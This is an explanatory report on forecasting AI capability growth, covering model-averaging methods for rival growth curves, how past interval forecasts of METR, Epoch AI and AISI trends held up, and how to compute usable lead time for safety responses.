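The estimate of acceleration also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems) reports that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. The case for acceleration therefore rests partly on a few recent points that outsiders can't test.

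Continued acceleration, the last row of the table, needs a lasting cause. The use of AI in research, METR's main explanation for the current speed-up, would be one, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI assistance also seems to have only a weak effect on overall progress. Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate of a few months earlier. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only about a twofold gain for the company.

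The feedback produces superexponential growth only if AI's contribution rises faster than new improvements become harder to find. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. That analysis would help most in choosing between a superexponential and a logistic curve. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

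The result may also not apply to AI progress as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. On another measure, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

METR's public time horizons offer an independent check on whether the pace has doubled. In January, METR estimated that the horizons of models released since 2023 were doubling every 131 days. If the pace had doubled since then and horizons followed the index, the doubling time would now be about 66 days, or 2.2 months, compared with the 3.6 months in press reports of the November update. These figures don't yet contradict each other, because a line fitted over several years dilutes a recent change and the public series excludes unreleased models. But a year of growth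 from 40 hours would lead to about 400 hours at the slower rate and about 1,750 at the faster one. That gap is large enough to show up even in noisy measurements, provided that METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

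## What interval results when several curves are kept in play?

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can keep several, weight them with probabilities that add up to 1, and combine their forecasts into what statisticians call a mixture. Sampling from the mixture means drawing a curve according to the weights, then drawing an outcome from that curve's forecast.

The more common practice is to pick the best-fitting curve and treat it as certainly correct. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argued that this usually understates the uncertainty. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, thought that model uncertainty was probably more serious than the kinds of uncertainty to which statisticians had given far more attention.

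### The variance rule

Suppose curve k has weight w_k and its forecast has mean μ_k and variance σ_k². The mean of the mixture, μ, is the weighted average of the curves' means. Its variance is

Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (μ_k − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance within the curves, and the second is the variance between their means. Relying on one curve amounts to setting the second sum to zero.

This does little harm close to the data, because the curves agree there. The table applies the rule to the three curves from the invented series, with equal weights. Its units are squared doublings of the time horizon, and it uses the straight line's prediction variance for all three curves.

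| Months after the last release | Variance within curves | Variance between curves | Share from between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 24 | 0.88 | 5.95 | 87% |
| 36 | 1.34 | 28.5 | 95% |

The values in the last column are somewhat too high, because a curve with an extra parameter has a wider interval of its own than a straight line does. Still, after two years most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the curve's shape, and a more precise slope estimate would barely reduce it.

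Draper found the same pattern in real data from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had records from 23 earlier flights, none launched below 53 °F, and the forecast for Challenger's launch was 31 °F. Draper fitted six curves relating temperature to the chance that a seal would erode. Five of them nearly matched at the recorded temperatures, but their median estimates at 31 °F ranged from 69% to nearly 100%. The mixture's variance was more than twice that of the single curve used in an earlier analysis.

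### A mixture for 125-year tasks

The crossing dates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* allow the same calculation for AI. The 95% intervals for the date when AI reaches a 50% horizon of 125 years are 2.3 years wide for the straight line, 3.7 for the quadratic and 4.1 for the power law. Together, the three intervals span 5.3 years, from July 2028 to October 2033. These fits predate the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues have since added, so the dates illustrate the method and are not a current forecast.

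Weighting the curves equally gives a mean date of December 2030. If each published interval comes from a roughly normal distribution, the variance within curves averages 111 squared months and the variance between curves is 180 squared months, or 62% of the total. For the post's one-month threshold, the variance between curves is 47% of the total.

Calculating percentiles requires an assumption about the shape of each curve's forecast. Suppose that the wait from January 2026 is lognormal under each curve (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a 95% interval that matches the published one. This reproduces the published means to within three months. The equal-weight mixture then has a median of December 2030 and a 95% interval from October 2028 to mid-2033, which is about 4.7 years wide, twice the width of the straight line's interval. It is narrower than the full 5.3-year span because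 only the quadratic puts much probability near the early end, and only the straight line and the power law put much near the late end.

Averaging the three lower bounds and the three upper bounds gives an interval from August 2029 to about the end of 2032. That interval, 3.4 years wide, is too narrow because the averaging ignores how far apart the curves' forecasts are. Taking 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean gives 5.6 years, which is too wide because this mixture is flatter than a bell curve and has thinner tails.

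The result also depends on the weights:

| Weight on straight line / quadratic / power law | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Spring 2029 | December 2030 | November 2032 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | Mid-2029 | October 2031 | January 2033 |
| 0% / 50% / 50% | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2031 |

In the post, the weights in the last row represent someone who believes in superexponential growth but has no preference between the two versions. Dropping the straight line moves the median about nine months earlier and the 90th percentile more than a year earlier. The early end hardly moves because the straight line contributed almost nothing to it.

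### When one curve never reaches the threshold

The table leaves out the post's fourth curve, which levels off and almost never reaches 125 years. Suppose it gets a weight of 10%, the other three get 30% each, and "almost never" counts as never.

The median moves by only four months, to April 2031. But the mixture now has a 10% chance that the date never comes, so the 90th percentile is "not reached" and an 80% interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile has no upper end. The 89th percentile is still around October 2033. The mean no longer exists, because "never" can't be averaged with dates, so the variance rule can't be applied to the dates either.

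A forecaster can instead give the chance of having crossed the threshold by particular dates:

| By the end of | Chance that the horizon has reached 125 years |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2030 | 46% |
| 2031 | 62% |
| 2032 | 83% |
| Ever | 90% |

Averaging the chances in each row would have produced the same numbers, so these results don't rely on a mean date. The calculation works with any weight on the levelling-off curve. Equal weights on all four shapes would put 25% on that curve and give a median of December 2031. With more than 50% on it, there would be no median.

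Forecasting the horizon on a fixed date creates the opposite problem. A curve with a finite-time singularity gives an infinite horizon after the singularity, so any weight on such a curve makes the mean horizon infinite from then on. The upper percentiles also become infinite if the forecast goes far enough ahead.

### Where the weights come from

#### Bayesian model averaging

The standard Bayesian method starts with a prior probability for each curve and multiplies it by how well that curve predicted the data:

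weight of curve k ∝ prior probability of curve k × P(data | curve k)

P(data | curve k) averages the likelihood over all the parameter values that the prior allows. A flexible curve can produce many different datasets, so it gives less probability to any one of them, which penalizes its extra parameters.

In the Challenger example, Draper gave all six curves the same prior probability. The data reduced the probability of the curve with no temperature effect from 17% to 0.5%. The three simplest curves with a temperature effect ended up at 28 to 30% each, and the two with an extra term at about 6% each. Nearly all of the gap between those two groups came from the penalty for extra parameters, which in Draper's approximation is a factor of √(n/2π) for each one, where n is the number of observations.

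The penalty is sensitive to the choice of formula when there are few observations. Suppose a straight line and a quadratic fit 15 AI models equally well and are given equal odds beforehand. Draper's version gives the quadratic a weight of 39%, while a common version that leaves out the 2π gives it 21%. Draper warned that the approximation was meant for large samples.

When the curves fit about equally well, their weights depend mostly on the priors. In the invented series, two years of data favoured the superexponential curve over the straight line by about 1.2 to 1. A forecaster who first gave the superexponential curve a 20% weight would move to 23%, and one who started at 80% would move to 83%. Another year of data would raise the total evidence to about 4 to 1, but the two forecasters would still be far apart, at 50% and 94%.

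The METR reanalysis treats the curves' fit scores as tied, although the best and worst differ by about 6 points. Converting that gap directly into odds would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1. Treating the scores as tied is safer, because a few unusual results can easily produce a gap of that size.

#### Predictive stacking

Stacking looks for the blend of curves that predicts best, without asking how probable each curve is. It leaves out each result in turn, lets every curve predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that maximise

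Σ_i log(Σ_k w_k × p_k(result i | the other results))

Stacking, which chooses the curves' weights by how well the blend predicts left-out results, suits cases where none of the curves is exactly right. Bayesian averaging tends to put all the weight on one curve as data accumulate, even if a blend would predict better. But if the curves make nearly the same predictions about the left-out results, almost any weights score equally well, so stacking can't show which curve deserves more weight.

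Stacking also doesn't test extrapolation, because it leaves out only one result at a time. Draper proposed using hindcasts instead, and adjusting the weights until the combined forecasts are well calibrated. For AI time horizons, few past dates have enough earlier data to fit a curve, and the forecasts from neighbouring dates would overlap.

#### Equal weights

Equal weights don't have to be estimated, and they have a good record. Clemen's review *Combining forecasts* (1989) concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

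In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) compared 29 growth curves. They sorted the curves into three classes by the timing of the inflection point and found it easier to identify a suitable class than the best single curve, so they combined forecasts.

With equal weights, the forecast still depends on which curves are on the list. Giving one third each to the straight line, quadratic and power law puts two thirds of the weight on faster-than-exponential growth, because two of the three curves are versions of it. Splitting the weight equally between the exponential and faster-than-exponential families gives the 50/25/25 row in the table above and moves the median from December 2030 to October 2031. A forecaster should therefore divide the weight between families first and then between the curves within each family.

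#### Expert judgement

Many forecasters set the weights informally. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. If the alternative was a doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5, which would have reached about 46 hours, her adjustment was equivalent to giving the faster trend roughly a fifth to a quarter of the weight. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

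Judgement can shift quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That same month, Naam used OpenAI's data on real work to argue that such forecasts were badly wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about which data should count, and a formula for the weights would not settle that.

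A curve with a prior probability of zero keeps a weight of zero under any method, however strongly later data support it. Draper recommended including plausible curves whose forecasts differ widely. He also considered reserving some probability for possibilities that nobody has thought of, but found no principled way to decide how much to reserve or where to put it.

### How well do combined intervals work?

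Most of the direct evidence is about intervals from single models. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that forecasters usually calculate intervals from one best-fitting model, and that these intervals tend to be too narrow because models forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a forecaster's blog post, reports that 95% intervals from one common family of time-series models may contain only 71 to 87% of later outcomes. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes.

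Using three curves instead of one widened the 125-year interval by a factor of 1.2 to 2.0, depending on which single curve was the comparison, so the adjustment is about the right size. But a mixture of curves corrects only for the choice of model. The blog post also lists the risk that the process behind the historical data won't continue, and adding curves fitted to the same data doesn't remove that risk.

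*Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995) uses simulated data to compare three ways of calculating an interval for a single growth curve: an approximate formula for the variance, the joint distribution of the parameter estimates, and the bootstrap. In Meade and Islam's 1998 comparison, which also used simulated data, combined forecasts tended to beat the individual curves. Such tests are easier than real forecasting because the researcher chooses the process that generates the data and can make sure that the candidate curves include something like it.

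Draper's oil-price example is a harder test. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts used ten economic models to forecast oil prices under twelve scenarios. Averaging the models under their main scenario gave about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13.

Draper later combined all twelve scenarios and ten models, and allowed for each model's own forecast error. The 90% range became $20 to $92. About 40% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models and 20% from the models' own errors.

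The actual price of $13 was still outside the range, and even below the 1st percentile of $14. Draper considered the wider forecast a clear improvement because it made $13 unlikely rather than virtually impossible, and he noted that all the information needed for it was available in 1980. But he chose the weights after the actual price was known. The combined forecast's average was also further from that price than the original's, at $46 against $39, because scenarios with a sudden cut in supply raised it.

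AI forecasts can't yet provide a better test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

### One range or separate scenarios?

The argument for averaging is that people who have to act need one set of probabilities. Someone deciding whether to finish a safety measure by 2030 needs the chance that the threshold comes first, and three separate intervals don't give it. Draper made this argument about oil. Decision makers needed the likely price with all the uncertainty included, and a range that assumed the main scenario left some of it out.

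Averaging also hides why the range is wide. The mean in the worked example, December 2030, is six months before the straight line's 95% interval begins. Someone who reads "late 2030, give or take two years" wouldn't learn that the width comes mostly from disagreement about the curve's shape, or that new data could resolve it.

Sarma and colleagues prefer scenarios, and recommend using forecasts to structure planning instead of debating precise probabilities, as defence planners prepare for a possible war without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want observable triggers for reconsidering the plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Triggers work well with rival curves because the curves predict different dates for reaching the same threshold, so the actual date shows which curve is predicting less well.

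Readers may mistake one scenario for the forecast. The oil group warned against this, but it called its main scenario a "plausible median case" and wrote in its report that the uncertainty was mostly about how fast prices would rise. One of the other eleven scenarios resembled what happened. According to Draper, governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like these.

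METR faced the same choice in 2025 and published two straight-line extrapolations without a superexponential one. Its researchers expected growth to become superexponential eventually, but thought a forecast based on that would be too speculative for an academic paper because it would depend heavily on priors. They could not determine from the data whether each doubling would take 10% or 20% less time than the last. If the horizon starts at one hour and first doubles in seven months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 38 months if each doubling takes 10% less time, 28 months if each takes 20% less, and 52 months if the doubling time stays constant.

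The researchers also thought that their two dates for month-long tasks, 2027 and 2029–2030, already roughly bracketed their uncertainty. That was reasonable because the curve's shape matters less for such a near threshold. It would not have been enough for 125-year tasks, where the quadratic's central date is a year and a half before the start of the straight line's interval.

Draper recommended publishing the combined range together with each model's forecast and weight, so that readers could judge whether the combination was sensible. For the AI example, that means printing the three intervals, their weights and the chance of never reaching the threshold next to the combined dates. Readers who trust only the superexponential curves could then drop the straight line and get a median of spring 2030.

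## How have past intervals for AI progress held up?

Few prediction intervals for AI progress are old enough to check against outcomes. Most outcomes so far have landed above the upper end, largely because growth sped up. A smaller number of forecasts predicted progress sooner than it happened.

### METR's 2025 trend a year later

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, with a time horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 166 to 240 days. Those two figures imply the following range for early February 2026, 346 days later:

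- slow end: 1 hour × 2^(346/240) = 2.7 hours
- fast end: 1 hour × 2^(346/166) = 4.2 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, almost three times the top of the range. Growing from one hour to 12 in 346 days means doubling every 97 days. Ranges calculated the same way for other frontier models are also too low.

| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Range from the 2025 trend | Estimated horizon |
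|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 164 | 1.6–2.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 273 | 2.2–3.1 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 346 | 2.7–4.2 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 556 | 5.0–10 hours | about 40 hours |

The last figure, a working week, comes from a press report that Faisal relays. The first estimate is 1.2 times the top of the range, and the last is almost 4 times. Random scatter would have put some models inside or below the range, so the likelier explanation is that growth was faster than the fitted slope implied.

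The range was also too narrow to begin with, because it rests on a confidence interval for the slope and ignores how far the starting model and the new model each lie from the trend. If both scatter by half a doubling, as in the invented series, the standard error after 346 days is

√(0.16² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.73 doublings,

where 0.16 is the contribution of the slope. The 95% prediction interval then runs from 1.2 to 8.5 hours. Its top is seven times its bottom, compared with 1.6 times for the range above. It still doesn't reach 12 hours, but it overlaps METR's own interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3.

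The forecast also depends on the starting model. The fit behind the 166-to-240-day interval already included OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Extrapolating from o3 gives a horizon of 4.3 to 6.3 hours for February 2026, and the upper end of that range falls inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

METR measured Opus 4.6 near the ceiling of an enlarged suite. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. But each of METR's alternative calculations for Opus 4.6 gives at least 7 hours, and the November figures make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact.

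Another warning was that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance alone would usually put it (p = 0.006). The paper's 143-day doubling time for 2024 models gives a forecast of 5.4 hours for February 2026, just inside the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval. A forecaster who had put some weight on the faster trend would have done better than one who used only the headline interval.

### Ranges that forecasters chose themselves

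Cotra's January 2026 forecast of 15 to 40 hours for the end of the year is a fairer test, because she meant it as a range for a future measurement. By early March, she had abandoned that range because of Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

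The outcome may fall above her January range but below her March guess. If 40 hours was the frontier level when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the trend to about 85 hours by 31 December. Outcomes should fall outside a 20th-to-80th percentile range four times in ten, so one miss isn't evidence of overconfidence. The revision shows how much a single noisy measurement can change a careful forecaster's estimate.

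The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked its 2026 panel to forecast the best 80% time horizon by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart on 8 May, had nearly reached the panel's median with almost eight months left. If the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the year-end figure would be more than three times the median. The median was probably too low, since a model nearly reached it so early, but this doesn't mean the panel's interval failed, because outcomes should exceed a median half the time. The comparison is rough because estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

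Forecasts of more distant events have not resolved, but their revisions can be checked for bias. A calibrated forecaster's revisions should not lean consistently in one direction, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. Part of the change between surveys could be noise, since wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years.

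### The UK's trend for cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates time horizons for hacking tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) describes two revisions in about half a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

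A doubling time of eight months means growth of 2.8 times a year and 8 times over two years, while 4.7 months means 5.9 times a year and 34 times over two years. Extending the November line for two years would therefore have given a value less than a quarter of the February line's, before counting the two newer models.

AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the past fit was stable, but this check doesn't measure how far the next model will land from the line. AISI also wrote that its exponential fit was "not a future prediction", so the new models' results don't count as a failure of a forecast interval.

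The size of the miss is hard to measure. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text they process) per task to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit probably makes growth look slower than it is.

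A model's capability can also change after its first test. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A trend chart with one point per model leaves out such improvements.

### The break in Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI scales its Capabilities Index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Statisticians call a lasting change like this a structural break.

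Suppose a forecaster had extended the old trend of 8 points a year from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.6 in February 2024. The forecast for 18 November 2025 would have been 140.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 that day, so the forecast was too low by nearly 14 points, or 1.7 years of growth at the old rate. Uncertainty in the scores does not explain the gap, because even a forecast starting from the top of the interval for Claude 3 Opus gives 144.7, which is below the bottom of the interval for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.5.

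Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data and compared how well they predicted the later data. A pair of straight lines did best on three of the four measures, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the new growth rate was uncertain.

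A forecaster in early 2024 could not have fitted the two-line curve, because no company had yet released a reasoning model. In a later estimate, Epoch AI split the data by type of model instead of by date and got 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the others. That is a 2.3-fold speed-up, compared with about 1.9-fold when the data are split at April 2024.

A forecaster can estimate how often breaks occur, even though nobody can forecast their dates. The index goes back to December 2021 and has one clear break in about four years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 22% in the next year and 53% in the next three. If they come every two years on average, the chances are 39% and 78%. These figures are rough because they are based on one event, but they mean that a three-year interval with no allowance for a break rests on an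 assumption that is probably false.

The roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic may be a second break. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of METR's doubling times appear above, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of his range is the bottom of METR's. His forecast and METR's estimate may not refer to exactly the same quantity, but the part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI is still about 1.7 times, well above his range.

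### Benchmark forecasts with measured errors

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of time horizons, because scores exist for dozens of models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then forecast each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

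Two of the methods predict a benchmark score directly from the release date or from the computing power used in training. Owen (2024) had already predicted scores from computing power, adjusting for models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. The other four methods first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across benchmarks.

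The table gives the typical error for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date with PC-1 as an intermediate step worked best, with an error about a third smaller than that of a direct forecast from the date. Forecasting from computing power with Elo as the intermediate step worked worst. Pimpale and colleagues expected these errors to be noisy because each group had few frontier models.

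They then used release date and Elo to forecast the scores of AI agents in January 2026. They chose these inputs because they are still public, while few developers of frontier models still disclose the computing power they use. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they forecast 66% for the best-equipped agents and 55% for agents with a simple set-up. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 87% and 54%, respectively.

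If errors are roughly normal, the backtest's typical error of 0.095 suggests that about 80% of outcomes should fall within 12 points of the forecast. For the best agents on Cybench, that gives a range of 54 to 78%. This width is a minimum, because the backtest used benchmarks that don't require agents to take actions and pooled errors from different forecast distances. Ranges near 100% also have to be lopsided, since no score can exceed the maximum.

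The set-up around a model can change its score by more than the forecast error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. This 29-point gap is more than twice the 12-point margin. Any score forecast needs to state which set-up it refers to, or whoever scores it can choose an outcome that fits.

### Forecasts that came too early

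Progress has also fallen short of forecasts. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best score had risen by only 0.8 points. Extending the trend of 8 points a year from GPT-4 would have given 133.5 at the end of February 2024, about 7 points too high. That forecast line remained too high for 21 months, until OpenAI's o1 passed it in December 2024, and was then too low for at least a year. Errors that keep the same sign for so long are a reason to distrust intervals that are calculated as if errors were independent.

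GPT-4's score has an interval 18 points wide, so part of the apparent pause could be measurement error. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the trend best. A forecaster who had assumed the faster growth seen on the other measures would have overshot on WeirdML, although its record is short.

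At the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* curve for the 80% time horizon was 2.5 doublings too high, which is about ten months ahead of actual progress at four months per doubling. The sigmoid forecast described earlier was too low, and models passed its ceiling within months.

The clearest current case is the slow growth since June that Naam reports from OpenAI's internal data. This could be a pause like the one after GPT-4, but many forecasts are meant to predict something closer to real research tasks than to a benchmark. If the slow growth lasts, forecasts could be too low for METR's suite and too high for actual work at the same time.

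### Setting the width from past errors

Instead of deriving an interval from a statistical model, a forecaster can measure how wrong the forecasting method has been. The steps are:

1. Make hindcasts from a set of past dates.
2. Extend each one to several distances, such as 6, 12 and 24 months.
3. Record each error as the outcome minus the forecast, on a logarithmic scale if the quantity grows exponentially.
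4. Collect the errors for each distance and add their 10th and 90th percentiles to the new forecast to get an 80% interval.

If past forecasts were mostly too low, the new interval extends further above the forecast than below it. Percentiles are unreliable when there are only a few past errors. In that case, a forecaster can use the forecast plus or minus 1.28 times the root mean square error as an 80% interval, assuming the errors are roughly normal.

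In a small example using Epoch AI's published scores, a forecaster starts from the best score on 1 January and 1 July of each year, beginning in July 2022, and predicts growth of 8 points a year.

| Forecast distance | Errors, in points | Typical error | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −4.0, +3.2, −4.0, +2.5, +6.0, +2.5, +1.2 | 3.6 | ±4.6 |
| 12 months | −0.8, −0.8, −1.5, +8.5, +8.4, +3.7 | 5.2 | ±6.7 |
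| 24 months | −2.3, +7.7, +7.0, +12.2 | 8.1 | ±10.4 |

The typical error grows by a factor of 1.4 when forecasting 12 months ahead instead of 6, and by 1.6 when forecasting 24 months ahead instead of 12. For each doubling, the expected factor is 1.4 if errors come only from accumulated shocks and 2 if they come only from a wrong slope, so the observed growth falls within that range. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, the one-year interval corresponds to about five months of progress either way.

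These errors make the forecasts look better than they should in one respect, because the rate of 8 points a year comes from Epoch AI's later analysis and a forecaster in 2022 would have had to guess it. Using today's data also hides revisions. For example, Epoch AI's score for o1 was 142.3 in one release and 142.7 in a later one, and METR's March 2026 correction lowered some time horizons. A strict hindcast would use the figures published as of the forecast date.

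The method can also fail completely when the trend breaks. On 1 January 2024, a forecaster would have had only two one-year errors to work with, both −0.8, which suggest an 80% interval of about one point either way. The error over the following year was +8.5.

#### How many past errors are enough

If past errors are independent and come from the same process as the next one, the range from the smallest to the largest of n errors contains the next error with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). An 80% interval therefore needs at least nine past errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 39.

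The six one-year errors in the table come from overlapping periods, so they provide far less evidence than six independent errors would. Forecasts made in January and July 2024 both cover the second half of that year, when o1 came out, so their errors of +8.5 and +8.4 mostly reflect the same event. The record from July 2022 to January 2026 contains only three non-overlapping one-year periods and one two-year period. Nine non-overlapping one-year errors would require nine years of data after the first fit, and nine non-overlapping three-year errors would require 27, but METR's series starts in 2019.

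Forecasting more often adds little independent evidence about how well the intervals held up. Monthly starting dates would produce dozens of one-year errors, but neighbouring ones would share 11 of their 12 months. Adding other benchmarks doesn't help much either, because the same models set the records on most of them and a new training method can raise scores on all of them at once.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it compared curves. It scored forecasts of the next model and of all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose 6 months as its main distance because the record was too short for anything much longer. If every release counts equally, months with many releases dominate the average error, so Epoch AI also scored the forecasts on daily values interpolated between releases. It tested its ranking by dropping one observation at a time and checking whether a different curve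 came out best.

Six months is short compared with how far ahead forecasts about month-long or year-long tasks have to look. A forecaster can use measured errors for forecasts up to about a year ahead, but beyond that needs a rule for how errors grow. The hindcasts on 53 technologies provide one, because those records are long enough to test forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Applying the rule to AI assumes that errors in AI forecasts grow in the same proportions, and the forecaster has to add the chance of a break in the trend separately.

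## How should an indicator's usable lead time be reported?

A person who has to respond to a forecast wants to know how long they can wait before they start. The crossing date alone doesn't tell them, because the newest measurement is already some weeks old when they see it and the response itself takes time. Usable lead time subtracts both:

usable lead time = cautious crossing date − measurement delay − preparation time

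All three terms are in months, counted from the release of the newest model in the data. "Cautious" means an early percentile of the crossing date, such as the 10th, which leaves a 10% chance that AI models reach the threshold sooner.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives equal weight to a straight line, which reaches the threshold after a median of 29 months, and a superexponential curve, which reaches it after a median of 20. The combined forecast has a 10th percentile of 14 months, a median of 24 and a 90th percentile of 41. The evaluator publishes the newest model's result 2 months after the model is released, and the response, perhaps a security upgrade at an AI company, takes 9 months. The usable lead time is 14 − 2 − 9 = 3 months using the 10th percentile, which is the cautious choice, and 24 − 2 − 9 = 13 months using the median.

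The two readings differ in the risk they accept.

| Months waited after publication | Response ready, in months from the last data point | Chance that the threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3% |
| 3 | 14 | 10% |
| 6 | 17 | 20% |
| 9 | 20 | 33% |
| 13 | 24 | 50% |

The right percentile depends on how bad it is to be early or late. Suppose that each month of being ready too soon causes a loss of c and each month of being late causes a loss of k. If p is the chance that the threshold has already been crossed by the planned date, planning for a month later avoids a loss of c with probability 1 − p and adds a loss of k with probability p. The two balance when p = c/(c + k). The 10th percentile therefore suits someone for whom a month late is nine times as bad as a month early. If it were 99 times as bad, the 1st percentile would be right. The 1st percentile is about 9 months in the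 example, so a response started on publication day would be ready two months after it. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still act differently, which is a reason to publish several percentiles.

The late end of the forecast has little effect on the cautious lead time. If the forecaster moved 10% of the weight to a curve that never reaches the threshold, the 10th percentile would move by less than half a month.

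### Acting on a measured crossing

Some plans wait until a measurement shows that AI has crossed the threshold. In the example, the measurement arrives 2 months after the crossing and the response is ready 9 months later, so it is 11 months late. A trigger that leaves enough time has to be lower:

trigger level = threshold × 2^(−(delay + preparation)/doubling time)

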